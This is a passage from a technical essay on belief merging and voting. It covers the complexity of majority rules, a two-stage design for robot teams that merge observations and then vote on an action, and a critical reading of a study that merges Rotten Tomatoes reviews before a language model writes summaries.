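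It can also be hard to compute. Novaro and colleagues place the difficulty of their rules between NP and *PP*, the class of yes/no questions that a randomised computer can answer quickly with an error probability that may be only just below one half. Their majority rules are PP-hard. For each issue, a rule like TrueMaj has to compare how many models of each goal make it true with how many make it false, and a goal over 40 issues can have more than a trillion models. The *approval rule* picks the outcome that satisfies the most goals, which is the same as merging with the sum and the drastic distance. Like minisum, it is Θ₂ᵖ-complete.

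### Robots that merge observations and then vote on an action

A team of robots may have to establish the facts and then choose an action. Nearly every test gives different results for these two tasks. The robots' observations are partial, concern facts and can stay uncertain. The decision must be definite and concerns a short list of actions, and the robots may have a stake in it because of their battery levels. The natural design has two stages, with merging for the observations and voting for the action. Slavkovik reports that earlier work on how a group should choose its goals based on its beliefs also recommends a two-step procedure.

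Merging observations and wishes in a single step can give a badly wrong result. Let y mean "there are casualties in the west wing" and g mean "we go to the west wing", and suppose the team's rule is g if and only if y. Robot 1 has seen casualties and reports y. Robots 2 and 3 don't know whether there are casualties, but they report ¬g because their batteries are low.

| State | Robot 1 (y) | Robot 2 (¬g) | Robot 3 (¬g) | Sum |
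|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties, and the team goes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No casualties, and the team stays | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

Minisum merging gives the result that there are no casualties. Two robots' reluctance to move has outweighed the only observation, although neither robot disputed it. In a two-stage procedure, the team first merges the observations and accepts y. The rule then requires the team to go, and the robots vote only on how to do so, for instance on which robot carries the stretcher and which stays behind as a radio relay.

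The second stage can use both kinds of constraint that Endriss describes. Each robot's vote must be consistent with the merged beliefs, so no robot may vote on the assumption that the west wing is empty. Only the collective decision has to stay within the energy budget.

Some experimental evidence supports settling the facts first. Slavkovik cites experiments with robots in which the premise-based rule did better than both the conclusion-based rule and minisum when the premises were atoms.

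The design has two weak points. First, merging may leave the facts open, in which case the team has to vote on plans that cover several possible states, such as splitting up between two wings. If one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the team also needs probabilities, as in Williamson's proposal. Second, a robot that foresees the vote can distort its reported observations to prevent an action it dislikes. Separating the stages makes this easier to detect, because the team can check reported observations, unlike preferences, against the robot's sensor log.

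### Film reviews merged before a language model writes

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) apply belief merging to film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. Language models that summarise conflicting reviews tend to smooth over the disagreement and favour the majority, so the researchers combine the opinions first and use the model only to write the summary.

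The data come from Rotten Tomatoes and cover 914 films with about 94 reviews each. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. Critics openly disagreed on at least one aspect in about 40% of films. An interpretation gives each aspect a 1 or a 0, so there are 128 possible interpretations. The program selects the one with the smallest total distance to all the critics, ignoring aspects that a critic did not mention, and averages the interpretations that tie. A language model then turns each result into a sentence and combines the sentences into a short summary.

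They compared this with two other methods, including *Fusion-of-N*, in which the model gets all the reviews and combines them while it writes. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries out of ten for coverage (how fully a summary includes the important opinions) and contrast (how clearly it expresses disagreement).

| Model that writes | Coverage, Fusion-of-N | Coverage, merging | Contrast, Fusion-of-N | Contrast, merging |
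|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 1.45 | **6.89** | 1.18 | **6.42** |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.84 | **7.21** | 3.25 | **6.79** |
| Qwen3-4B | **7.09** | 7.03 | **6.68** | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | **7.17** | 7.13 | 6.36 | **6.71** |
| GPT-5 | **7.03** | 6.88 | **6.66** | 5.13 |

With merging, the results depend much less on which model is used. Merging greatly improves the poor scores of the two LLaMA models (three and eight billion parameters), makes little difference to the Qwen models and lowers both of GPT-5's scores in the table. GPT-5 improved on other measures, such as groundedness (how well the reviews support the summary's claims), which rose from 8.11 to 8.52.

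The label "belief merging" is misleading here, however, because the seven aspects are an agenda. The researchers fixed them in advance, and every review answers the same seven questions, with some gaps. They also imposed no constraint linking the aspects. Without such a constraint, minisum amounts to issue-by-issue majority voting, a result Belardinelli and Grandi also prove for databases with an odd number of sources. If 60 critics praise the script and 34 fault it, the merged result for the script is positive.

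Aghaebe and colleagues present merging as an alternative to majority voting that keeps disagreement visible, but a script that critics favour by 60 to 34 gets the same merged value as one that all 94 admire. Only an exact tie is recorded as a mixed opinion. The input to the language model that writes the summary doesn't show that a third of the critics disliked the script, so the model cannot report this. It can still contrast aspects rather than critics, for example by writing that strong performances do not make up for a weak plot. GPT-4.1 may have given credit for contrasts of that kind. The lower contrast score for GPT-5 fits this reading, since GPT-5 could describe the critics' disagreements when it was given the reviews themselves.

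The gains for the small models probably also have a simpler cause. With merging, the model has to write up seven short statements instead of summarizing 94 reviews. In the paper's worked example, on the film *The Words*, both LLaMA models responded to the full set of reviews with programming code or instructions for writing a summary. So the experiment is good evidence for combining opinions before a small model writes them up, but it gives no reason to prefer merging to counting votes, because the two coincide here.

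By these tests, the case has a fixed agenda with "undetermined" answers. It also raises a question that comes before all seven tests, whether the group needs a single position at all. Vote counts for each aspect are more useful to a reader who wants to know how far critics disagreed, and the program could easily pass them to the language model. Merging would add something if the program kept comments that don't fit the seven headings. For example, the comment that the pacing works for people who know the novel can be written as a formula, but a form with one box for pacing has no place for it.
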